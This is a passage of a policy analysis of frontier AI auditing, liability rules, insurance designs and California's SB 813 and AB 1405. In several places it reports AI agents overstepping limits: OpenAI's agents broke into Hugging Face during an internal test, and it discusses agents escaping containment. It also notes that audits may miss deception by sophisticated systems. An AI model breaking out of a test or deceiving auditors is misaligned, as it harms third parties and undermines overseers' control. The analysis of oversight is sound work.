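Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing and revocation powers are harder to use than to create. Its original system already had both on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. False reports continued because hardly anyone checked them. Repeating a random sample of audits would cost little to add to any licensing scheme and would take less expertise than supervising every audit.

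Reputation gives auditors another reason to be strict, since a certificate from an auditor known to approve everybody is worth little. But customers may learn that an auditor is lax only after a disaster. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the risk of collapse had not made it careful enough with Enron's accounts.

Independence rules are meant to remove conflicts of interest before they bias an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person leading an audit own no direct stake in the company, and that audit firms keep their consulting work separate, disclose financial ties, and make staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, similar to the body the United States created for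 corporate auditors after Enron.

Dean Ball, Weil, Trout and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's co-authors, though the paper notes that they don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. Several other co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

Limiting how much of an auditor's income comes from one client is a familiar safeguard, but it is difficult to use in such a small industry. Other professions start to worry about an auditor's independence when a single client provides 10% or 15% of its income. An auditor that worked only for six frontier developers, and was paid equally by each, would get about 17% of its income from each and could stay under the limit only by finding other customers.

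Brundage and colleagues also accept that paying auditors the same whatever they conclude isn't enough, because an auditor may still soften its report to get hired again. They think the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry instead, and they wanted progress toward a new way of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They don't recommend a particular option because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial. Their openness to other sources of payment considerably narrows their disagreement with Weil. If an insurer or a public fund chose and paid the auditor, the developer could no longer reward leniency, even if the auditor carried no insurance risk.

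### What a thorough AI audit would examine

Even an independent auditor can miss a danger that its audit doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of or tampering with important data and models, and harm from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence.

They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a sound check of one product can mislead auditors about the rest. A developer might guard its best-known chatbot well while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. A model might become more dangerous when the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. The public service might be secure while the model's weights are easy to steal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an auditor who looked only at released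 products would have missed the relevant safeguards.

An auditor would therefore test the models and the software around them, find out how the company uses its computing hardware, and study how it makes decisions. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written safety policy.

The paper defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

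| Level | Typical length | How the auditor gets its evidence | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests one system and relies heavily on the company's statements | Differences between policy and practice, and undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Repeats some of the company's tests, reads internal records and interviews staff | Problems outside the sample, and deliberate concealment | $1m or more |
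| 3 | Several years | Has full access to models and relevant staff, and monitors changes continuously | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Uses tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they are small compared with the $30m of precautions in the example, and even smaller compared with what frontier developers spend on computing. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for these companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the second might be feasible by mid-2026. The third and fourth levels would need new technology, which they hoped could be ready in 2027 if large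 investments began soon.

As of December 2025, most outside assessments fell short of even the first level. Evaluators usually had the same access to a model as any customer. They tested it once, often for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and developers then kept updating it. According to the paper, there was no known outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Specialized evaluation organizations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total, which could limit how quickly audits spread even if every developer asked for one.

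Some cases show that outside scrutiny can improve safety without a sanction when the developer is willing to listen. The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR could see an unredacted version of a related safety document, which let it comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits to reach level one. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

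Evaluations that developers joined voluntarily don't show what happens when a developer refuses access. The participating developers negotiated confidential contracts and had considerable influence over what evaluators could publish. An evaluator that criticized one model too harshly could lose access to the next. The paper recommends that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. The White House accord doesn't specify how deep its external assessments should go, so a signatory could satisfy it with a few weeks of tests on a single model.

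## Harms larger than any developer can pay for

A developer may learn from an honest audit how dangerous its system is and still spend too little on safety, because it can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this limit weakens the threat of damages. To someone with $30,000, an accident that does $100,000 of harm costs no more than one that does $30,000. A utility with $100m might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay for most of that damage.

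### A developer with $300m

Suppose the developer in the precaution example is strictly liable for the whole $1bn accident but has only $300m.

| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Damages it expects to pay | Its total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $30m | $30m | $100m |
| $10m | 4% | $12m | $22m | $50m |
| $30m | 1% | $3m | $33m | $40m |

The developer spends $10m. Another $20m of safety spending would prevent $30m of expected harm but save the developer only $9m in damages.

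The developer will also release systems that society would be better off without. If a system would earn $35m before safety costs, the developer expects to make $13m from it and so releases it. But with $10m spent on safety, the system costs society $50m including that spending, so releasing it leaves society $15m worse off.

Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability when firms have limited assets. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Suppose courts treat $30m of safety spending as reasonable care. A developer with $600m in assets will spend the $30m, because if it spent only $10m it would expect to pay another $24m in damages. Under strict liability the same developer spends only $10m. This counts somewhat against Weil's preference for strict liability, but in the example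 the choice of rule matters only for developers with between $500m and $667m. A developer with $300m spends $10m under either rule.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that Shavell treats the cost of care as non-monetary. A developer's safety spending is mostly money, and victims can't collect money it has already spent, so safety is slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. With this adjustment, the developer's three totals become $30m, $21.6m and $32.7m, a change too small to matter here.

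### What compulsory insurance can fix

Liability insurance would provide more money to pay a court's judgment, but a judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy it. If the developer spent $30m on safety, full cover would add $10m, of which $7m would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. Its total cost would be $40m, compared with $22m if it spent $10m on safety and went uninsured.

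A law could require the developer to buy the policy. If the premium tracks expected harm, the developer then faces the same costs as one that could pay in full. It therefore spends $30m on safety and no longer releases the system that earns only $35m. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* cites a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes where companies are judgment-proof.

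If the insurer can't see the safety spending, moral hazard makes full cover worse than none, because the developer spends nothing instead of $10m. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a government may then do better to require a minimum level of assets. In the example, a minimum of about $667m would admit only developers that would choose to spend $30m. But it would also shut out the developer with $300m when its system was worth having, such as one that earned $60m and cost society $50m. Shavell shows that this is why the best minimum is always lower than the full harm.

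According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Weil would limit moral hazard by having the insurance pay only after the developer's own assets had run out. The developer would still have about $300m at stake, so it would spend $10m on safety even if its premium didn't depend on its behavior. The drawback is that any accident big enough to trigger the policy would also bankrupt the developer.

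None of these designs works well once the harm exceeds what the insurer can pay. Suppose the system also has a 0.01% chance of causing a $1tn catastrophe, which amounts to $100m of expected harm. The developer could halve that chance for $20m, preventing $50m of expected harm. But an insurer whose policy paid up to $20bn would expect to save only $1m in claims, so it couldn't afford a discount large enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer.

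### What developers could pay today

In 2025, Trout considered whether AI developers could pay a $20bn liability, an amount chosen because it seemed to be the most insurance any one company could buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much, since their net assets were in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but many startups probably couldn't. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic because they mostly owned things that lose value in a bankruptcy, such as software and brands, and California law lets their engineers leave for a competitor. To pay $20bn, they would have had to persuade investors to put in more money just after a disaster.

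Both companies look much richer now. Investors valued OpenAI at $300bn in March 2025. By September 2026 it was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn, according to a Bloomberg report covered in Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. Anthropic's revenue run rate was more than $65bn at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), compared with about $2bn in Trout's paper. On these figures, either company could probably raise $20bn after an ordinary accident. But victims can't collect damages from a valuation, and a disaster that led to enormous claims would also lower it.

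Some catastrophes would still be far beyond them. Weil uses the cost of COVID-19 as a yardstick for an AI-enabled disaster.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $20bn | The most insurance one company can buy, on Trout's estimate |
| $100bn | The yearly cap on payouts under the federal terrorism insurance program |
| $1.1tn | The combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers |
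| $1.4tn | The valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking |
| $16tn | The estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States |

Even a developer that could pay wouldn't be liable for all the harm it caused. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150bn in today's money, but lost lives and destroyed property account for only $56bn of that. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers spending less. American courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses like these, so a developer that caused a similar disaster might be liable for little more than a third of the cost.

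Trout concluded that competition and overconfidence distort developers' choices at least as much as limited assets do, which surprised him because he had previously argued otherwise. His instinct is that Sam Altman or Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash for accidents. This is plausible, but only a hunch. It also concerns sums that large developers could raise, so it doesn't show that limited assets are unimportant when the loss could run to trillions.

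### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a court could charge the developer for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this through punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that the developer can pay for but that could have been much worse.

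Let U be the cost of the catastrophe and q its probability, so that its expected harm is qU. The developer pays only if a related smaller accident happens, which has probability p. For its expected payment to equal qU, each smaller accident has to carry extra damages of about

qU/p

If q is 0.01% and U is $1tn, the expected harm is $100m. In the precaution example, p is 1% when the developer spends $30m on safety. To cover the expected harm, the developer would then have to pay $10bn for each accident, on top of the $1bn in compensation.

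This would reward the precaution that insurance couldn't. Spending $20m to halve the chance of a catastrophe would cut the extra damages from $10bn to $5bn and save the developer $50m on average. The developer would therefore take the precaution, provided it could pay the damages and expected the court to notice the lower risk.

Weil suggests putting some of the extra money into an AI safety fund, but victims would have to keep enough to make suing worthwhile. Weil thinks the gravest AI disasters would involve the same failures as the Hugging Face breach: weakened safeguards and broken containment. That makes the breach a good candidate for near-miss damages, but a court can only increase an award if the victim sues, and Hugging Face said it didn't want to.

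**Estimating the risk.** Expert witnesses may disagree enormously about q. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that jurors would estimate the risk the developer should have recognized when it trained and released the particular system, and wouldn't have to decide how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The accident would give them some evidence of that risk, though they shouldn't read too much into it. Weil thinks rough estimates would be good enough, as long as juries didn't consistently guess too high or too low.

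When jury awards are right on average, a developer expects to pay the right amount only if it can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose the right award is $10bn, and juries are equally likely to choose $1bn or $19bn. The average award is correct, but a developer with only $10bn for these damages would pay either $1bn or $10bn, an average of $5.5bn.

Additional damages might not make a poorer developer any more careful. One with $300m already loses everything in the $1bn accident, so owing another $10bn wouldn't change its incentives. Weil's plan therefore also needs compulsory insurance, and as he understands it, policies currently cover at most around $10bn. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the law there would have to change.

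The formula produces sums nobody could pay when the harm is human extinction. One of Weil's illustrations includes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. American regulators value a life at roughly $10m, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000tn. The expected harm is then $80bn, and with p at 1%, the damages for each near miss would have to be $8tn.

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, they also have no precedent for basing the amount on a disaster that didn't happen. Judges could change both rules, but they couldn't limit the changes to AI, so Weil thinks legislation is more likely.

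Legislation can't remove the constitutional limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they went significantly beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation. A $10bn punitive award after a $1bn accident is ten times the compensation and might survive. If a near miss did only $10m of harm, the same award would be 1,000 times the compensation, far above the range the Court described.

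An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensatory damages, and some of the justices considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But that harm was the intended result of a fraud, which is much easier to punish than an unintended one-in-10,000 risk.

A developer might also prevent near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose it cuts p from 1% to 0.1% while q stays the same. If courts still add $10bn to each accident, the expected extra damages fall from $100m to $10m, even though a catastrophe is just as likely. Courts could make up the difference by raising the extra damages to $100bn per accident, but few developers could pay that.

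Readers of Weil's summary raised this problem, and he agreed it was real. He would award the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A developer whose chatbot defamed someone would owe little or nothing extra, while one whose agents escaped from a test might owe a lot. This refinement is sensible, but it gives juries another uncertain quantity to estimate.

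Weil also argues that many precautions help prevent both small accidents and catastrophes. He mentions protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do. If he is right, ordinary damages already reduce the risk of a catastrophe somewhat, and a developer would find it harder to prevent only the small accidents.

### Sharing the cost, as nuclear operators do

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers didn't offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 responded by limiting the operators' liability, and the present system pays for an accident in layers:

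1. Insurers cover the first $500m or so. They pool their money in a joint body called American Nuclear Insurers.
2. All the operators then contribute, whichever of them had the accident. Trout and colleagues put this layer at about $13bn. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the maximum contribution to about $158m per reactor in 2023, which makes it roughly $15bn for some 95 reactors.
3. The government stands behind the rest. The Act doesn't promise a particular sum, but it commits Congress to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate the public.

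The second layer gives every operator a stake in the other operators' safety. It does much less to deter the operator that causes an accident, because that operator pays no more per reactor than the others. Anyone copying the Act for AI would need to fix this.

One way to cover harms larger than a developer can pay for is shared residual liability, under which the responsible developer pays first and other frontier developers cover only what it can't. For example, if a developer with $100bn caused a $500bn catastrophe, it would lose everything, and five rivals would split the remaining $400bn, paying $80bn each.

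With so much at stake, developers would want to know how carefully their rivals were working, and they could judge that work better than most insurers or officials. But they compete fiercely and guard their research. Unless the law let them inspect each other or let a common inspector do it, a careful developer would pay for dangers it could not reduce.

Weil has estimated that holding several companies liable instead of one raises the largest harm they can pay for by less than a factor of ten. Even six developers worth $1.4tn each couldn't cover a $16tn disaster.

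### Public money behind private insurance

Before September 11, 2001, commercial insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of coverage as it had before. Some construction projects stopped because lenders required insurance that property developers could no longer get.

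Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring insurers back. Insurers have to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares their losses from a large attack. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the remaining losses, and the program has a limit of $100bn a year. Weil points out that Congress could choose a different limit for AI.

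The federal program kept insurance available, which matters for compensation and the economy. It does little for deterrence, because the government charges nothing in advance for its share of the risk. Trout and colleagues call the program a subsidy and report evidence of moral hazard. A public backstop for AI could create the same problem on a larger scale, though they note that the government will probably step in after a disaster whatever it says beforehand. If so, it might as well require something in return, such as better security or a premium.

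A premium would make the backstop more like a tax on danger. For the system with a 0.01% chance of a $1tn catastrophe, the full premium would be $100m. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests charging for extinction risks this way too, even though nobody would ever collect on the policy. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, a premium would still work if the catastrophe came without warning. But officials would have to estimate q before they had evidence from any accident, the same difficulty that led Weil to prefer liability to a tax on AI risk.

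Private investors could take on some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds. They receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A trust holds the money from the start, so the investors can't turn out to be unable to pay. Trout and colleagues expect these bonds to play a small part, as they do in cyber insurance, where they supply about 0.5% of the cover. The bonds are expensive, and investors know much less about an AI system than its developer does.

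### Which insurance a law should require

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. He compares two versions.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms it covers | A wide range, including small accidents with products | Specific catastrophes |
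| Minimum cover | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| What insurers can exclude | A great deal, probably including catastrophes | Not the disasters that the law names, such as failures of critical infrastructure or biological attacks |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including one owned by the developer | Only insurers with strong finances, and no pure captives |

Under the broad version, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers. They would set rough prices, sell modest policies and learn more from claims as they came in. That is a reasonable way to learn about frequent, small losses, but insurers can't rely on it for catastrophes, because they would have to wait for several to happen.

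The ordinary insurance market probably could not supply enough coverage for the narrow version. Trout wants legislators to use that shortage to push frontier developers into founding a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Either body would be the only insurer of these risks, so no competitor could undercut it after it had paid for safety research.

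A mutual would also return any savings to its members. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators lend staff to their industry's inspection body. Nuclear operators have their own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues consider critical to the industry's success in regulating itself.

A pure captive, which insures only its parent company, would have none of these advantages. It couldn't spread the cost of safety research across the industry, and it would probably go along with a parent that wanted to take more risk. Allowing captives would also favor the richest developers, because smaller ones can't insure themselves and might find no one else willing to insure them.

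Specialist insurers might price rare disasters better than skeptics expect. A 1981 study inferred from American nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The government's main study had estimated one per 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both estimates with actual accidents and found that the insurers' was closer. But the insurers had inspected similar reactors for years and had limited their own losses. Adjusted for inflation, the most they will cover has barely grown since 1957.

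Insurers failed to foresee September 11, and AI insurers could likewise miss dangers that nobody has thought to model. Trout would require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, which could help them notice a danger before they could price it reliably.

The narrow design is clearly the better of the two for catastrophes, but the proposed cover is small. A $2bn policy would pay for all the harm in the precaution example and lead the developer to spend $30m. Halving the risk of the $1tn catastrophe would save the insurer only $100,000, so it wouldn't pay for the $20m precaution. Trout suggests that above some level of damage, larger potential losses don't make companies or insurers much more careful. That may be true when the same safeguards prevent both large and small disasters, but it isn't when the worst disasters need their own precautions.

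If every frontier developer underestimates the same danger, a mutual that they own and staff may underestimate it too. Trout's requirement for a strong financial rating gives outsiders some say, but the agencies that issue those ratings know even less about AI than the developers do.

### Where payment after the event fails

If a disaster kills everyone or leaves no working courts, no one can collect damages or an insurance payout, or enforce shared liability. Any financial incentive for the developer to prevent such a disaster has to come beforehand, through damages for near misses or through insurance premiums.

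Near-miss damages fail if the developer doesn't expect any near misses. Weil concedes that this depends on what the company's leaders believe. If they think their system will either work or fail catastrophically, they won't expect a lawsuit over anything in between. A company could also gain so much power from a new system that no court could make it pay, or release one so quickly that the harm was done before the first case ended.

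Financial penalties may not deter some AI leaders much, even when they expect to pay them. Trout points out that the heads of the main AI companies describe the race to build human-level AI as a contest over humanity's future. Someone who believes that may accept a high risk of bankruptcy to win. A startup that expects to fail if it falls behind has even less to lose, since a damages award can't hurt it much more than falling behind would.

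A rule that requires a developer to contain and secure a system before training it can work even if nobody is able to sue afterwards. For it to work, officials must know which precautions to demand and have the power to stop a developer that hasn't taken them.

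## Giving private certification legal weight

Officials who don't know which precautions to require can let private verifiers choose them, and a legislature can tell courts how much weight to give the resulting certification. California enacted such a law, SB 813, in September 2026. The bill initially offered near-immunity for certified AI systems but ended with much weaker protection, so its successive versions cover most of the range of legal weight a legislature could give certification.

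### What a certificate can do in court

The strongest effect certification could have is immunity, which means that a victim who sues a certified developer loses even if she can prove the developer was careless. Ball's safe harbor would work this way for most harm caused by misuse.

A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is weaker, and how much weaker depends on what the victim must do to overcome it. In the weakest form, once she produces some evidence of carelessness, such as an expert's testimony, the jury decides the case as if the presumption had never existed. This form helps a developer little, because a victim suing for negligence has to produce such evidence anyway.

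Legislatures can make a presumption harder to overcome. For example, Texas presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard. To overcome that presumption, the victim has to prove that the standard didn't adequately protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. Proving that a whole standard is inadequate is a much bigger task than criticizing one product.

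A certificate can also be ordinary evidence, which the jury weighs with everything else. Or it can have no effect, as happens automatically under strict liability, where the developer's care isn't in question. If Weil persuaded courts to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, a presumption of reasonable care wouldn't help a certified developer, though immunity would still protect it.

Standards can also count against a developer that departs from them, most strongly when the standards are law. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. Departing from a voluntary standard is only evidence of negligence, though it can be strong evidence. Unlike the protection a certificate gives, this effect can apply to developers that never joined a certification scheme.

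### Why industry custom doesn't settle the matter

*The T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat case that Judge Learned Hand decided in 1932, shows why courts don't simply accept an industry's own standard. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast a weather warning, and some captains who heard it took shelter. The captains of these two tugs had no working receivers.

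Hand held that the tugs' owner should have supplied radios, even though only one tug line generally did, because a reliable receiver cost little compared with a barge and its cargo. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that courts must have the last word on what care the law requires.

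The same reasoning applies to the precaution example. Even if every AI developer spent $10m on safety, a court could require the $30m that is best for society.

Medicine is the main exception. Courts have traditionally let doctors' customary practice define reasonable care, partly because they doubt that jurors can judge medical decisions. Ball has similar doubts about jurors in AI cases. But medical customs mostly affect doctors' own patients, whom doctors have professional and commercial reasons to protect. An AI developer may follow customs that neglect strangers and still lose no business.

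*The T.J. Hooper* helps victims less when nobody has developed a better precaution. The radios in that case were already on sale, and one company's tugs carried them. A victim of an AI accident would similarly need to point to a safeguard that the developer could have used.

Granting certified developers immunity would exempt them from the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* that a company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. A court could no longer ask whether the certifier's standard was good enough.

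### How much liability has to remain

In the earlier example of a lenient verifier, a developer that would otherwise be strictly liable for the full $1bn cost of the accident spends only $10m on safety if that is enough to earn a certificate with full immunity.

Now suppose certification leaves the developer with a share, s, of its liability. A law could do this by covering only some kinds of harm or by reducing the damages. In millions of dollars, and ignoring the verifier's fee, the developer's cost is

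10 + 40s if it spends $10m, and 30 + 10s if it spends $30m.

It spends $30m only when s is more than two-thirds.

| Share of liability left | Cost if it spends $10m | Cost if it spends $30m | What it spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (immunity) | $10m | $30m | $10m |
| 50% | $30m | $35m | $10m |
| 80% | $42m | $38m | $30m |
| 100% (no effect) | $50m | $40m | $30m |

The certificate must reduce liability by even less if some victims would have lost in court even without it. If courts would hold the developer liable for only 80% of accidents without a certificate, the certificate has to leave more than 83% of that liability in place to keep the developer's total share from falling below two-thirds.

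Under negligence, the threshold is lower. A developer that spends $30m on care owes nothing more. If it spends only $10m, and π is the probability that a jury looks past the certificate and finds it careless, its expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 40π. It therefore spends $30m if π is more than one-half. The developer would stay at $10m if the certificate created a presumption that victims overcame 40% of the time, but it would spend $30m if the certificate convinced only one jury in four.

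Certificates with demanding requirements pose the opposite problem, because developers may not want them. Suppose a strictly liable developer expects to pay for only 60% of the harm it causes. Without a certificate, it spends $10m on safety and expects to pay $24m in liability, for a total cost of $34m. A certificate that required $30m of safety spending would leave it with $6m in expected liability before any legal protection. The developer would seek the certificate only if it removed more than a third of that $6m, bringing the total cost below $34m.

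A certificate should therefore give very little legal protection if its standard is lenient, but it may need to give a good deal if the standard is strict. A law can't make this distinction if it gives every certificate the same effect.

The reverse effect can avoid this problem. Suppose the standard requires spending $30m, and a developer that spends less expects to pay for 80% of the harm instead of 60%. Spending $10m would then cost the developer a total of $42m, compared with $36m if it met the standard. It would therefore spend the $30m, and victims would keep all their claims.

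### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

The March 26, 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have required the attorney general to designate private bodies that could certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defense to any claim for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described this as near-total immunity.

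The defense also covered businesses that used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software, puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. A business would be better off not investigating a certified system it used, since what it learned might be used to show that it caused harm intentionally.

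The committee contrasted the bill with SB 1047, which would have set a minimum level of safety. The bill's immunity would instead set a ceiling, because developers would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. The committee also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards. Certifiers would check their own independence, and the bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

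Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, objected much as Hand might have. It said that courts could already consider a company's argument that it had met good industry standards, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor.

Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear.

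The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 1 version. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the victim presented admissible evidence that the court found to the contrary. This looks like the mildest kind of presumption, so it would probably have blocked few lawsuits. The Appropriations Committee thought the presumption might even encourage some claims and make trials more complex.

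By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a state commission would designate IVOs, with no stated benefit in court for the developers they certified. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, since a developer would have had to pay for an audit with little to gain except customers' trust.

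A later version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analyzed, had minimum standards for testing whether a system met California's legal requirements and advanced standards for testing whether it substantially exceeded them. A court could have given more weight to an audit against the advanced standards, but the final law doesn't include this distinction.

| Version | Who designates the verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
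|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney general | Full defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney general | Presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| January 5, 2026 | New state commission | None specified |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Weil wrote in late July 2026 that SB 813 had failed, and he criticized its liability shield. By then the bill no longer contained the shield, and it became law six weeks later.

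### What the final wording does

The enacted text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" under a standard identified through the law relevant, but not conclusive, when someone claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. A law firm's guide to the new rules, published on Mondaq, calls the provision's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

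The clause refers to whether an audit took place, regardless of what the auditor found. A developer could cite an audit that identified serious problems, though the victim would presumably then want the jury to see the findings. The clause does not favor defendants, since an audit may be relevant as evidence that the developer was careful or that it knew about a danger and ignored it.

It's also unclear which standards count. The agency has to consider existing standards when it decides what qualifies an organization as an IVO, but most of the criteria it must write concern the verifiers' expertise, independence and methods. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for AI systems.

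Existing California law lets developers set much of the standard themselves. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's new laws define a "covered" audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had carried out its own plan. If the plan called for only $10m of precautions, a jury should ask whether that was enough, as Hand did about the tugs.

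SB 813 doesn't create liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, which still allows a victim to use the failure alongside other evidence. It also doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

The clause changes little for developers, because courts could already consider a good audit, as Consumer Attorneys had argued. It mainly prevents courts from treating an audit as either irrelevant or conclusive. This limited effect is sensible while nobody knows how good the audits will be, but it gives developers only a modest reason to pay for one.

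### Who may conduct an audit, and who chooses them

California enacted a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the industry shouldn't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. Registered auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks may also become IVOs.

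An auditor can't accept a covered audit if it has a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to affect its judgment, and it can't review its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the audit's subject at the client company within the previous 12 months. The report must list any deficiencies, how to fix them, and the audit's limitations. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy some of these rules through their profession's regulator.

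An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor hoping to work for a developer could still audit it leniently and apply for a job soon afterward.

SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The verifier still has an incentive to please the company in order to be hired again. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, and members of the public can report misconduct. Relying on complaints is weaker than Gujarat's random back-checks, because outsiders rarely see enough of an AI audit to know that it was careless.

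Governor Gavin Newsom brought the timetable forward on September 18. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027 instead of January 1, 2028, and the registry of auditors by December 1, 2027 instead of January 1, 2029. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by November 16 on whether frontier developers should have to let IVOs work inside their offices, and whether IVOs should verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. He also asked about a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

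The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented on November 18, goes well beyond SB 813. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while training, developing and deploying their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Gillian Hadfield was one of the report's four expert advisers, and its proposal is much closer to her compulsory scheme than to Ball's voluntary one.

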